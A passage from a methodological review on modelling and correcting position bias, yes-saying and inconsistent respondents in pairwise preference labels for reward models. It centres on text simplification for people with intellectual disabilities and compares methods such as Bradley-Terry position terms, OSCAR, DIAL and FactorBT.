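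Preferring longer or shorter texts is different from having a bias that grows with length. Liu and colleagues model the length preference with a separate term, based on the logarithm of the ratio of the two texts' lengths. The term is zero when the lengths are equal and changes sign when the texts swap places, so it follows the text and not the position. *JudgmentBench* tested for such a preference in 300 comparisons. The researchers regenerated the lower-quality output to reverse which output was longer, and annotators judged the pairs again. They estimate that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better outputs was associated with length.

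In text simplification, choosing the shorter text may be sensible, because short texts are often easier. A preference for shorter texts is a problem if respondents don't understand them any better, and only comprehension questions can test that.

### From pattern to likely cause

| Pattern in the data | Likely cause | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| The first column wins every comparison | Someone re-sorted the file by winner | Look for the order in the tool's logs |
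| Agreement near 100% with sides unchanged and near 0% with sides swapped | Automatic taps on one side, or a very strong recency bias | Start the reading voice on the right for half of the pairs |
| Lean to one side on ordinary pairs, correct answers on clearly unequal ones | Steady pull that matters when the texts are close | Estimate $b$ from swapped pairs |
| Lean to one side even when the text there is clearly worse | Automatic taps, or inability to tell the texts apart | Comprehension questions |
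| Balanced sides, about 50% agreement in both orders, correct answers on clearly unequal pairs | Ordinary pairs too similar | Use pairs with larger differences, or add "I can't choose" |
| Balanced sides, about 50% agreement in both orders, chance results on clearly unequal pairs | Guessing, or a misunderstanding of the task | Explain the task again and repeat the practice pairs |
| Taps alternate between left and right | Alternating habit | Clearly unequal pairs |
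| High agreement in both orders, but different choices from other people | Real preference | Ask what made the other text harder |
| Many more double yeses than double nos | Yes-saying, or missed reversals if the first question usually named the easier text | Randomise which text the first question names |
| Lean grows towards the end of the session | Tiredness | Shorter sessions |
| Lean grows with the length of the texts | Forgetting the first text, or not reading to the end | Reading times |

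## Correcting for bias when fitting the reward

A team that knows roughly how much an option's position affects its respondents' choices can correct for this when fitting the reward. Every correction method assumes something about how the bias works, and if that assumption is wrong, the correction can leave much of the error in place or add a new one.

### One position term for all respondents

Davidson and Beaver's model of 1977 adds a constant $b$ to the log-odds of choosing the first option, much as a model of football results might add a constant for playing at home. In a reward model, this changes only the training loss. For each label, training minimises

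$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l + o\,b)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and the rejected text, and $o$ is 1 if the respondent saw the chosen text first and −1 if they saw it second. Training adjusts $b$ together with the network. After training, the team drops $b$, so the final reward depends only on the text. The same term works in DPO, where $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio replaces the reward.

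With this term, labels that go against the bias count for more. Suppose $b$ is −1.10, so respondents choose the second of two equally good texts 75% of the time. A tap on the first text then changes the reward gap three times as much as a tap on the second, which the bias already made likely.

Using the term $b$ means assuming that position affects every pair equally, and the order has to vary enough for the labels to determine $b$. In HF4ATS most texts appear in only one pair, so a large neural network can memorise which text won and fit the labels without $b$. It is safer to estimate $b$ first, from repeat pairs with swapped sides, and keep it fixed while training the network. Liu and colleagues took a similar approach when they tested OSCAR, their method for ranking language models from AI judges' verdicts. They estimated each judge's position effect on 594 questions and held it fixed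 while estimating the judge's sensitivity on another 198.

A team that compares only a few systems can fit the classical Bradley-Terry model with an order effect instead of using a network. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a software package that does this.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the position term to human labels too, using 18,576 judgments by people who compared two versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Estimates of overall preference from two random halves of the conversations agreed almost perfectly (a reliability of about 0.97). This shows that the estimates are stable, but a bias that the term failed to remove could be just as stable. The study also left out labels that failed an attention check, which in another project might exclude some of the people whose bias the term is meant to correct.

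One shared bias term may be enough for a single judge. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses one position coefficient for an AI judge that compares items on many features. It also fits a separate coefficient for each feature, but only to audit the judge, so differences between these coefficients can't affect the scores.

A shared position term works less well for a group of people with different habits. In the earlier example, 30% of respondents choose the second of two equal texts 94.5% of the time and the rest have no bias. Without a position term, the pooled labels keep 76% of the slope near equal quality. A shared term raises this only to 82%, because it corrects for an average bias that none of these people has. Separate terms would restore the full slope, given enough labels.

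### A separate term for each respondent

With few labels, a separate estimate for each person is unreliable. A common remedy is to pull each estimate towards the group mean, and to pull harder when the estimate is less certain. If $\hat{b}$ is the person's own estimate, $m$ is the group mean and $\tau$ is the spread (standard deviation) of true position effects between people, the adjusted estimate is

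$$\tilde{b} = m + w\,(\hat{b} - m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

The respondent who saw 40 pairs in both orders had an estimate of −1.10 with a standard error of 0.37. Suppose the group mean is −0.55, which is about what the HF4ATS left-hand rate implies for equal texts, and the spread is 0.5. The weight $w$ is then $0.25/(0.25 + 0.139)$, or 0.64, and the adjusted estimate is

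$$-0.55 + 0.64 \times (-0.55) = -0.90$$

Its standard error falls to 0.30. The predicted probability that this person chooses the second of two equal texts falls from 75% to 71%. If the person had seen only 10 pairs in both orders, with the same proportions of answers, the weight would be 0.31 and the adjusted estimate −0.72. With 160 pairs, the adjusted estimate would be −1.03.

Any program for logistic regression with random effects can estimate the mean, the spread and the adjusted values together. A team can also calculate the spread by hand by subtracting the variance due to estimation error from the observed variance. If the respondents' own estimates have a standard deviation of 0.62 and a typical standard error of 0.37, the spread is $\sqrt{0.62^2 - 0.37^2}$, or about 0.50. With 12 respondents, the data would fit a spread anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.99, so the adjusted estimate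 for the person in the example could be anywhere from −0.71 to −1.03.

The method assumes that people's position effects form a single cluster around the mean. This assumption fails if, for example, a quarter of the group always taps on the right and everyone else is unbiased. An unbiased person with an estimate of 0 and the same standard error would then wrongly get an adjusted value of −0.20. This error does little harm when the order is balanced. A plot of the individual estimates would show the two groups, and the team could then fit them separately.

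OSCAR also has a separate position term for each judge, but it pulls the estimates towards zero rather than a group mean. The pull is very weak, equivalent to assuming a spread of about 4.5 around zero, and would move the estimate of −1.10 only to about −1.09. It keeps estimates finite but barely stabilises those based on few labels.

### Tests on AI judges

OSCAR models the log-odds that judge $k$ prefers the response shown first as

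$$\gamma_k\,(s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}}) + b_k + \text{length term} + \text{family term}$$

The length term is the one described earlier, and the family term accounts for a judge favouring responses from its own family of models. The scores must sum to zero and one reference judge's sensitivity is set to 1 to fix the scale.

Liu and colleagues fitted versions of this model to 65,208 judgments by AI judges in four datasets. They tested how well each version predicted verdicts on questions not used in fitting. Their measure was log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual verdict. Lower is better, and giving each verdict a 50% probability scores 0.693. Adding only the position terms to a model with judge sensitivities reduced log loss by 14% to 23%. In the dataset with the largest gain, log loss fell from 0.623 to 0.482, so the typical probability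 given to the actual verdict rose from about 54% to 62%. The length and family terms made much less difference.

These results show that position strongly affects AI judges' verdicts. They don't show that the corrected scores are much better, because accounting for a judge's preference for the first response can improve predictions of its verdicts without improving the estimates of quality. Comparing the scores with human votes is a fairer test. Liu and colleagues used scores fitted to AI judgments to predict 1,689 votes by people on the same responses. Adding position terms reduced log loss from 0.569 to 0.560, a real but small gain of about 1.5%. The correction also changed the top-ranked model from claude-v1 to GPT-4, matching the ranking from the human votes, although only six models were ranked.

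The improvement is easier to measure in simulations, where the true scores are known. Liu and colleagues simulated five biased judges and made the longer response appear first in 85% of comparisons. With 10,000 judgments, the typical error in win probabilities was 0.024 for the full model and 0.116 for the model without bias terms. The 95% confidence intervals from the model without bias terms contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments but 36% of the time with 10,000, because the additional data narrowed the intervals around the wrong answer.

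The full model was much less accurate with few labels. Its rank correlation with the true order of the eight candidates was 0.99 with 10,000 labels and 0.83 with 1,000, or 200 per judge. At a minute per pair, a person needs more than three hours to give 200 labels.

#### Averaging both orders

Swap-and-average is a popular alternative because it needs no model of the bias, but the errors in the two orders cancel only when the options are equally good. Among the 15 AI judges whose sensitivity Liu and colleagues could compare, swap-and-average preserved a median of 93% of the sensitivity found with a position term. Llama-4-Scout, which had a strong preference for the second response, kept only 54%.

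Cai and colleagues, who proved that averaged answers generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores, also give an approximation for the size of the problem. When $b$ is small, averaging turns a true score gap of $x$ into about

$$x - \frac{b^2}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)$$

With $b = -0.55$, a gap of 1 becomes 0.93 and a gap of 2 becomes 1.89, so the gaps still nearly add up. If all respondents had a bias of that size, averaging would introduce little error. For someone who chooses one position 90% of the time, the gaps do not come close to adding up, so the fitted scores depend on which texts the team compared. A model with a position term can also use pairs that appeared only once.

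Some researchers record a tie when the answers from the two orders contradict each other. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, did this when using language models to compare student essays. One model, Mistral-7B, gave contradictory answers on 51.4% of pairs. Counting a tie as half a win for each essay is the same as averaging the two answers, and a strong position bias then makes the essays look closer in quality than they are.

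### Supporting a few human labels with many AI judgments

DIAL, the method by Cai and colleagues, fits a position term for each AI judge, removes the position effects, and extracts the preferences that the judges share. It then uses a small number of human labels to adjust this consensus.

Relying on the AI consensus can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. Scoring ten systems from human labels alone requires estimating nine independent numbers. If people's scores are proportional to the AI consensus, the human labels only have to determine how strongly people follow it, which is one number. In theory, the expected error is then nine times smaller. In simulations with 100 or 200 human labels, where the simulated people had exactly the same tastes as the AI consensus, relying on it cut the error by a factor of 8 to 14. When Cai and colleagues gave the simulated people different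 tastes, the error from relying on the consensus stopped falling, however many human labels they added.

DIAL therefore has an adaptive version, which minimises

$$\text{loss on human labels} + \lambda_{\text{AI}} \times \text{loss on AI judgments}$$

If the weight $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ is 0, only the human labels count. As it grows, the result moves towards the AI consensus. The method chooses the weight that should best predict a human label left out of the fit.

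Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on three datasets with more than 410,000 judgments by 21 AI judges. On the largest, a fit to human labels alone needed 800 labels to give usable scores in every trial, whereas DIAL produced good rankings from fewer. To stress-test the position terms, they kept only 5% of the comparisons in swapped order and added eight artificial judges that chose the first response 90% of the time regardless of its content. Fits with position terms predicted human labels about as well as before, while fits without them got worse.

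For prompts in languages other than English, a statistical test rejected the match between the overall AI consensus and human preferences in all 48 trials where the researchers could run it with the full set of labels. Refitting the consensus to AI judgments on those prompts alone fixed the mismatch. This remedy is unlikely to work if the mismatch comes from differences between readers. When adults with intellectual disabilities and experts read the same German sentences, the AI judgments are the same for both groups, unless the team instructs the AI judges to answer as a particular reader would.

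A more serious risk is that, with too few labels from inconsistent respondents, the reward could mostly reflect AI preferences, though the team would describe it as based on labels from people with intellectual disabilities. Inconsistent labels provide weaker evidence for departing from the AI consensus, even if the respondents' tastes differ from it as much as those of consistent respondents. Ignoring a difference in taste worsens the fit to the labels roughly in proportion to the square of how strongly the labels express it. Given the average kappas in HF4ATS, the respondents with intellectual disabilities would have to supply about eight times as many labels as the experts before the same difference in taste outweighed the consensus.

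*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns generally that treating an AI judge's labels as human ones can move the fitted reward away from the target population's preferences. A team can guard against this by reporting the chosen weight and testing the final reward on held-out labels from respondents. The team should also add a position term to the human part of DIAL, which has none, because otherwise the method treats respondents' position bias as part of their preferences.

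### Automatic taps and random flips

Position terms are suited to a bias toward one side that is constant across pairs. If respondents instead tap one side automatically on some pairs and judge the others properly, a different kind of model fits better.

Crowd-BT, from 2013, gives each worker a quality $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The probability that the worker prefers A is

$$\eta\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1 - \eta)\,\sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

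The formula treats the worker as reporting their honest choice with probability $\eta$ and the opposite choice otherwise. If the honest choice is equally often on the left and right, someone who always taps on the right agrees with it half the time, so their estimated $\eta$ is near 0.5. The formula then gives 50% for every pair and the labels don't affect the scores, which is correct for a worker whose labels carry no other information.

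Crowd-BT wastes information from people who tap automatically only some of the time. Suppose the easier text is equally likely to be first or second, and a respondent taps the second text automatically on half of the pairs and otherwise chooses the easier one 80% of the time. Their $\eta$ is 0.65, and Crowd-BT discounts all their labels equally. But every tap on the first text was a real choice, because the automatic taps were all on the second.

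FactorBT, by Bugakova and colleagues, uses this information. It gives the probability of choosing A as a mixture of sincere and automatic answers:

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + \lambda\,\sigma(\rho\,z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if A came first and −1 if it came second, $\rho$ is the worker's reaction to position, and $\lambda$ is the lapse rate. For the respondent in the example, a tap on the first of two nearly equal texts changes the score gap three times as much as a tap on the second. The model can include other irrelevant features, such as a page's background design.

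Bugakova and colleagues fit the model by maximising the likelihood for all workers together. They add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which keeps the scores finite. The result depends on the starting values, so a team should try several. The team can't tell a steady pull towards one option from automatic taps using close pairs alone, so it also needs labels for some pairs with an obvious difference.

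One advantage of FactorBT is that it was tested on labels from people. On real crowdsourced comparisons, it ranked items more accurately than earlier models, including Crowd-BT and a 2016 method that estimates each worker's position bias to filter out biased workers. Bugakova and colleagues object that filtering also discards good labels from people who are biased only when confused or tired. That objection matters for respondents with cognitive impairments, although the crowd workers were not selected for such impairments.

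#### Losses that assume random flips

Some training losses for noisy preference data assume that a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels has been flipped at random. This is Crowd-BT with the same $\eta = 1 - \varepsilon$ for every annotator. These losses don't need a record of the display order, which makes them attractive for existing datasets that lack one.

When the order of the texts is balanced, methods that assume random label flips also handle automatic taps well. If a share $\lambda$ of taps always goes to the second text, each text's chance of winning is exactly what random flips at a rate of $\lambda/2$ would give. The HF4ATS left-hand rate would correspond to a flip rate of about 13%.

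An unbalanced order breaks this equivalence, because automatic taps then favour one text. In the earlier example of two equally good texts, A came second in 60% of the showings and won 55% of all showings, which produced a false gap of 0.20. Suppose this happened because half of all taps went to the second text automatically. A loss that assumes 25% random flips then raises A's estimated win rate from 55% to 60%, which roughly doubles the false gap to 0.41.

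The table below compares the models for a respondent who chooses the second of two equal texts 75% of the time, because of either a steady pull or automatic taps. Each figure is the gap that a model fits to unlimited answers to one pair. The model with random flips uses the flip rate that gives the right slope on close pairs.

| Fitted model | True gap 1, balanced order, steady pull | True gap 1, balanced order, automatic taps | True gap 0, A second in 60%, steady pull | True gap 0, A second in 60%, automatic taps |
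|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Position term | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic taps, as in factorBT | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Random flips | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Models that include position remove the false gap between equally good texts, even if they misspecify the bias. Misspecification matters more when one text is really better. A position term then makes the gap too small if the respondent taps automatically, and factorBT makes it too large if the respondent has a steady pull toward one position. Modeling the bias as random flips works about equally well for both kinds of respondent, but only in balanced data.

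None of these models removes a bias towards a particular kind of text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state shifts labels systematically and that a reward model will probably learn the shift. In its example, the chance of preferring one response rises from 50% to 53%. This is a gap of 0.12 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but it adds up if it recurs across many similar prompts. For example, if tired respondents prefer whichever text is shorter, the reward will favour short texts, and a position term won't correct this.

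### Ties as a third answer

If the screen has a button marked "I can't choose", the team can use those answers instead of discarding them. Davidson's model of 1970 gives the three answers these relative chances:

$$P(A) : P(B) : P(\text{tie}) = e^{x} : 1 : \nu\,e^{x/2}$$

Here $x$ is A's lead over B, and $\nu$ measures how readily the respondent declares a tie. If $\nu = 1$ and the texts have equal scores, all three answers are equally likely. With the same $\nu$, if A leads by 2, the chances are about 67% for A, 9% for B and 24% for a tie. Ties don't affect the odds of A against B, so the scores keep their usual meaning. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends the model to comparisons of more than two items.

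The model assumes that people declare ties when the options are close. Pressing the tie button out of confusion or haste violates this assumption. Respondents also differ in how readily they use the button, so each should have their own $\nu$, pulled towards the group mean like the position effects.

How to combine ties with position bias depends on why the respondent reports a tie. Ai and colleagues add the position effect to $x$ in all three parts of the formula. For a respondent with $b = -1.10$, ties are then most common when the first text is better by 1.10, which is enough to cancel the bias. This makes sense if the respondent reports a tie because they feel torn between the texts. If they report a tie because they see no difference in content, ties should be most common when the texts are equally good, whatever the order.

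Counting each tie as half a win for both texts is simpler than using Davidson's version. Liu and colleagues compared the two in otherwise similar models. Davidson's version predicted the AI judges' verdicts slightly better in all four datasets, reducing log loss by less than 2% in each. A team with little data can reasonably use half-wins. It should still check whether a respondent's ties depend on position, since someone might press "I can't choose" mainly when the better text is on the side they usually ignore.

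### Yes-saying

For yes/no comparisons, the team can model the tendency to answer "yes" in the same way as a position effect and estimate it from reversed questions. Answers about single texts or opinions are harder to correct, and the evidence from questionnaires is discouraging.

*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* tested a common correction in simulations where the researchers knew how everyone would have answered without the bias. The correction gives each person an intercept that applies to all their answers, however the items are worded. Half the simulated items were worded positively and half negatively, and 40% of the simulated respondents answered some items inconsistently.

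The correction made the model fit the data much better but did not improve the estimates of people's scores. In a simulation of careless answers, where the inconsistent respondents got half the items wrong, the uncorrected model fit very badly and the corrected one almost perfectly. But the uncorrected model's scores correlated at 0.78 with the uncontaminated scores, while the corrected model's scores correlated at 0.76. The researchers reached the same conclusion for yes-saying.

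In an example from the paper, two people answer ten items scored from 1 to 4, and their true totals are 14 and 36. When both instead agree with every item, their totals become 24 and 26. This removes nearly all the difference between them, and no intercept can restore it. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a correction has worked.

Personal intercepts may work better for preference data than for questionnaires. A questionnaire is used to score each person, and the person's intercept is hard to separate from the score it is meant to correct. A reward model is used to score texts, so if many people rate each text, the sincere answers of some can make up for the automatic answers of others.

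They still assume that the bias is a constant shift. In the earlier example, a respondent who automatically says "yes" to half of all texts calls two texts easy 90% and 70% of the time, although their sincere rates would be 80% and 40%. An intercept corrects the high overall rate of "yes" but leaves the gap between the texts at 1.35 in log-odds instead of the true 1.79. A model that includes automatic yeses recovers the full gap if the team knows their share. The team can estimate that share from plainly hard texts. If the respondent calls half of those easy, the share is about 50%.

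### Differences between AI judges and people with cognitive impairments

The main tests of OSCAR and DIAL in 2026 corrected the position bias of AI judges. No published test seems to have applied any of these corrections to labels from people with intellectual disabilities or other cognitive impairments, and there are reasons to expect worse results.

One difficulty is the amount of data. The largest dataset used to test OSCAR has about 2,000 judgments per judge. A respondent who labels 60 pairs an hour would need about 33 hours to provide that many.

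People's bias may also change with text length and tiredness. Cai and colleagues simulated position effects that varied from pair to pair, while the fitted model still assumed one constant effect per judge. The error roughly doubled at the highest level of variation but stayed below that of models without a position term. However, the simulated variation was random and unrelated to the items.

Variation in position bias does more harm when it depends on text length. Suppose half the pairs are short and the respondent judges them without bias, but on the long pairs they choose the second of two equally good texts 90% of the time. A model with one position term makes small gaps between long texts 57% too small and small gaps between short texts 19% too large. Without that term, the gaps between long texts would be only slightly worse, at 64% too small, and those between short texts would be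 correct. Letting $b$ depend on length would solve this, but the team needs enough labels to estimate the dependence, probably by assuming that it is similar for all respondents. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) covers a related case, in which the order effect varies with the strength of the items.

No correction can recover preferences from a respondent who always answers by position, because the labels fit every possible set of scores equally well, as they do for someone who always says "yes". In tests by Liu and colleagues, one AI judge chose the first response in more than 99% of the comparisons it saw in both orders. When the model included this judge's position effect, the judge's estimated sensitivity was zero.

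Results just short of that limit are unreliable. Another judge, Mixtral-8x7B, also had an adjusted sensitivity of zero in one dataset, but in another the correction moved it from 19th to 15th of 20 judges by sensitivity. When nearly all choices follow position, the estimate depends on the few that don't. If only three of a person's 200 labels go against their usual side, those three could be strong preferences or slips of the finger.

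The HF4ATS labels would allow a first test on people if the files record which text was on the left. A team could fit the reward with no position term, with a shared term, and with a separate term for each respondent, then compare how well each version predicts held-out labels. One version might predict better only because it captures respondents' habits, so the team should also use each reward to choose between new texts and ask respondents comprehension questions about the chosen texts.

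## Deciding whose labels to keep, weight or replace

Even after a team has modelled position bias, some respondents' choices will depend on the texts much more than others' will. The team can keep everyone's labels as they are, give more weight to respondents with higher estimated sensitivity, drop the least consistent respondents, or replace them with experts, carers or AI judges.

Suppose 12 respondents each label the same number of pairs, and the two texts in each pair are nearly equal. Four respondents have a sensitivity of 1 and eight have a sensitivity of 0.4. If respondent $k$ has sensitivity $\gamma_k$ and the team gives their labels a weight $w_k$, the precision of the fitted score gap is proportional to

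$$\frac{\left(\sum w_k \gamma_k\right)^2}{\sum w_k^2}$$

The formula gives 1 for a single respondent with a sensitivity of 1, so its value for the whole group is the equivalent number of such respondents. The influence of the eight is their share of $\sum w_k \gamma_k$.

| Policy | Precision | Influence of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone, equal weights | 4.3 | 44% |
| Weight by sensitivity | 5.3 | 24% |
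| Drop the eight | 4.0 | 0% |
| Replace the eight with people of sensitivity 1 | 12.0 | 0% |
| Weight so that every respondent has equal influence | 2.7 | 67% |

Dropping the eight gives slightly less precision than keeping them, because their labels add more information than noise. If their sensitivity were below about 0.37, dropping them would be better than keeping them at equal weight. Weighting by sensitivity is at least as precise as either option if the team knows the sensitivities. With a few dozen repeat pairs per person, the team can estimate them only roughly, so some of the differences in weight would be due to chance.

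The precision figures assume that all 12 respondents have the same tastes. If they don't, dropping the eight gives a precise estimate of what the other four prefer, and collecting more labels from those four won't make it represent all 12. Replacing the eight with experts triples the precision, but two-thirds of the labels then describe what experts prefer.

### The four most consistent respondents in HF4ATS

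To test the effect of using fewer respondents, Gao and colleagues retrained each language model on labels from only the four respondents with intellectual disabilities who had the highest kappas. In a separate test, they used the four who agreed most with the others. The table shows the resulting win rates.

| Language model | All 12 respondents | Four most self-consistent | Four who agreed most with others |
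|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| LeoLM-Mistral | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that consistent labels matter more for training than whether the two texts contain the same information or which model wrote them. This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, which may still be true.

The researchers scored the models trained on the four respondents' labels against held-out labels from the same four people, so the test labels changed along with the training labels. More consistent labels are easier to predict, so the win rate can rise even if the model hasn't improved. The two most consistent experts had kappas of about 0.75, compared with an average of 0.57 for all four. This difference alone should raise a win rate of 0.61 to about 0.63. The models trained on those two experts' labels scored 0.61, 0.64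 and 0.68, an average of 0.64.

For the respondents with intellectual disabilities, the same calculation raises Llama 3.1's win rate only from 0.51 to about 0.52, so easier test labels probably don't explain its 0.61, but chance might. Gao and colleagues don't report how many labels each subset contained, but the three win rates match 65, 78 and 74 out of 128 pairs. On 128 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 0.41 and 0.59, and only Llama 3.1 is outside this range. A guessing model would score at least that far from 0.5 about once in 60 tries, and testing three models makes it more likely that at least one would.

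LeoLM-Mistral had the largest gain, but its win rate started at 0.44, which is worse than guessing. If bad luck caused part of that low score, almost any retraining would seem to help. Training it only on pairs it had written itself raised its win rate to 0.48, even though choosing pairs that way has nothing to do with the respondents' consistency.

The choice of the four respondents was also partly arbitrary. The fourth-ranked respondent had a kappa of 0.065 and the fifth 0.063. With about 42 repeat pairs, one more matching answer raises kappa by almost 0.05. Even if one person's true kappa is 0.1 higher than another's, their measured values will be in the wrong order about a third of the time. Two of the 12 respondents missed the sessions with repeat pairs, so the researchers couldn't have selected them however consistent they were.

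A better test would score both versions of each model separately on labels from the four selected respondents and on labels from the other eight. It would also include a comparison model trained on the same number of labels from four respondents chosen at random. The team should then ask people to judge texts by each version. In HF4ATS, people judged only texts by models trained on all 12 respondents' labels, so nobody knows whether selecting four respondents made the texts easier to read.

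### Low sensitivity and missing preferences

A respondent can have clear preferences and still fail a consistency test. Suppose two respondents have the same tastes and sensitivity, and each would choose the better text in a typical pair 80% of the time if position had no effect. One has no position bias and a kappa of 0.36. The other chooses the right-hand text 90% of the time when the texts are equal. If the sides are random each time, the second respondent's kappa is only 0.08, close to the HF4ATS average. A team that kept only respondents with a kappa above 0.2 would drop the second respondent because of a position bias that the team could have modelled.

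When Liu and colleagues added a position term, the sensitivity of the AI judge Mixtral-8x7B rose from 0.014 to 0.604, moving it from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. A team that dropped the three least sensitive judges would have dropped Mixtral only because the term was missing. Adding the term changed the bottom three in three of the four datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that low fitted sensitivity alone is not evidence that a judge is unreliable.

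Nobody seems to have refitted human respondents' sensitivities this way, so applying the correction to people is an inference. The mathematics is the same if position adds a constant pull. But a person's sensitivity may stay low after the correction because the texts were too similar, the person was tired or they didn't understand the task. It can also stay low because nearly every choice followed position, as with the AI judge that almost always chose the first response. In any of these cases, low sensitivity would show only that the labels give little information about the person's preferences, not that the person has none.

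Low agreement with other raters is an even weaker reason to drop someone. In *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), raters agreed only weakly on which text was simpler (weighted kappa 0.216, compared with 0.360 for how much information a simplification had removed). The paper notes that what seems simple depends on the reader. A respondent with unusual needs may therefore disagree with everyone else and still be right about which text is easier for them.

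### Carers and relatives

Most of the evidence on how well carers can answer for people with cognitive impairments comes from quality-of-life questionnaires. *Walk well*, the protocol for a trial of a walking programme, reports that earlier studies found adequate agreement between carers and people with intellectual disabilities on objective measures but poor agreement on subjective ones. It therefore planned to record carers' ratings as the carers' own views, not as substitutes for the person's.

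Later results are more mixed. *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults* compared Irish adults' answers with observers' answers about them. The correlation was 0.80 overall, 0.91 for independence, 0.71 for social participation and 0.69 for wellbeing. These correlations are high, but correlation isn't affected by a constant difference. It would be perfect even if every observer's rating were one point below the person's own. The study recommends interviewing the person whenever possible and keeping the two sets of answers separate.

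*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review, found that self-reports and caregiver reports differed most on independence. Some younger adults felt that their caregivers limited their independence, but caregivers who do this may not think they are limiting it. The Irish scale may have measured what people do more than whether they feel free to do it, which would explain the better agreement.

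Asking relatives to imagine the person's answer doesn't remove the difference between proxy ratings and self-ratings. In *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, relatives of 63 aged-care residents, 41 of them with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, gave both their own opinion and the answer they thought the resident would give. On average, both ratings were lower than the residents' own. The choice of proxy matters too. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* that nurses' ratings followed the self-reports of people with dementia more closely than relatives' ratings did.

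The question "Which text do you understand better?" is closer to the subjective questions, on which carers do worse. Carers in these studies did not predict preferences between texts, so a team that wants to use carers should first check how well they predict some labels that respondents have already given.

The team should not expect a carer's labels to agree closely with the respondent's. If the respondent's labels are as inconsistent as the HF4ATS average, even a carer who knew the person's preferences perfectly would match only 63% of those labels. A carer who matched 55% would be right about the underlying preference roughly 69% of the time, so each of that carer's labels would be more accurate than one of the respondent's own. But a carer's mistakes probably follow a pattern, such as always preferring shorter sentences, and collecting more of the carer's labels won't average that out.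 Collecting more of the respondent's labels does help if the respondent's mistakes are random or the team has corrected their bias.

Experts have the same disadvantage. The HF4ATS labels were too inconsistent to show how much experts' preferences differ from those of people with intellectual disabilities.

### AI labels and who gets the human ones

AI judges can label every pair cheaply, which leaves the team to decide where a small number of human labels would help most. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose spending them mainly on people whom the AI labels represent badly. For each person, they define a utility $U$ as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels used for that person. The value of replacing one AI label with a human one is then approximately proportional to

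$$s \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $s$ is the estimated error of the AI label, $w$ is a weight that the team can raise for a chosen group, and $\rho$ controls how strongly the method favours people with low utility. With $\rho = 1$, only the weight and the estimated error matter. With $\rho = -5$, which the researchers used in their experiments, correcting an error of the same size counts about 4.3 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.6 as for someone with 0.9.

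The researchers ran their training experiments with simulated personas. They doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas and collected simulated human labels for 20% of the comparisons. Language models trained on the mixture of these labels and AI labels recovered 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. The researchers also tested the selection step on opinion surveys, but not on respondents with cognitive impairments.

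The method treats each human label as the truth, which is risky with inconsistent respondents. Suppose the AI judge assigns a 50% probability to a person preferring one of two texts. Its expected squared error is 0.25. If the team replaces that estimate with one label from a respondent who is right 63% of the time, and treats the label as certain, the expected error rises to 0.37. Recording the label as a 63% probability instead lowers the error to 0.23. Even then, each label reduces the error only slightly, and the method would need to account for this before selecting whom to ask.

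The method can also collect too few labels from the people it is meant to help. Since the true preferences are unknown in advance, Ding and colleagues estimate the AI labels' error by comparing them with predictions from other AI models. If all the models are confidently wrong about what a reader with an intellectual disability finds easy, the estimated error is low and the method requests few labels from that reader. Raising the group's weight $w$ partly offsets this. It is safer to reserve a fixed number of labels for each respondent, whatever the AI models predict.

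### For and against screening

The argument for screening is that an invalid label misrepresents the person. If someone taps on the right out of habit, recording the tap as a preference attributes to them an opinion about the text that they haven't expressed, and the model may learn to write texts that suit them less well. Hollomotz applied this principle strictly in interviews, discarding most bare answers that nothing else supported. Gao and colleagues removed the respondent with an overwhelming side preference for a similar reason.

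Screening is also routine in preference research generally. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. In a project for people with cognitive impairments, a failed attention check may reflect the difficulty that the system should accommodate.

Screening tends to remove the people with the greatest impairments, which is the argument against it. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of randomised trials included people with intellectual disabilities. Even studies that developed measures for this population left out people who don't speak or who express themselves in other ways, and Kumar and colleagues warn that these people could be left behind. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* argues that people with disabilities should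 answer for themselves and that researchers should use proxies as little as possible, because most people find it hard to know what someone else wants. It concedes that some people have no functional way to communicate their answers.

Changing the interview format can include people whom a standard format would exclude. *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life* used an adapted sign-language interview with 61 deaf people who had intellectual disabilities. Forty-four, all with mild or moderate disabilities, completed it twice, six months apart, and their answers were reasonably stable. A researcher using an ordinary spoken interview might have concluded that these people couldn't report on their own lives.

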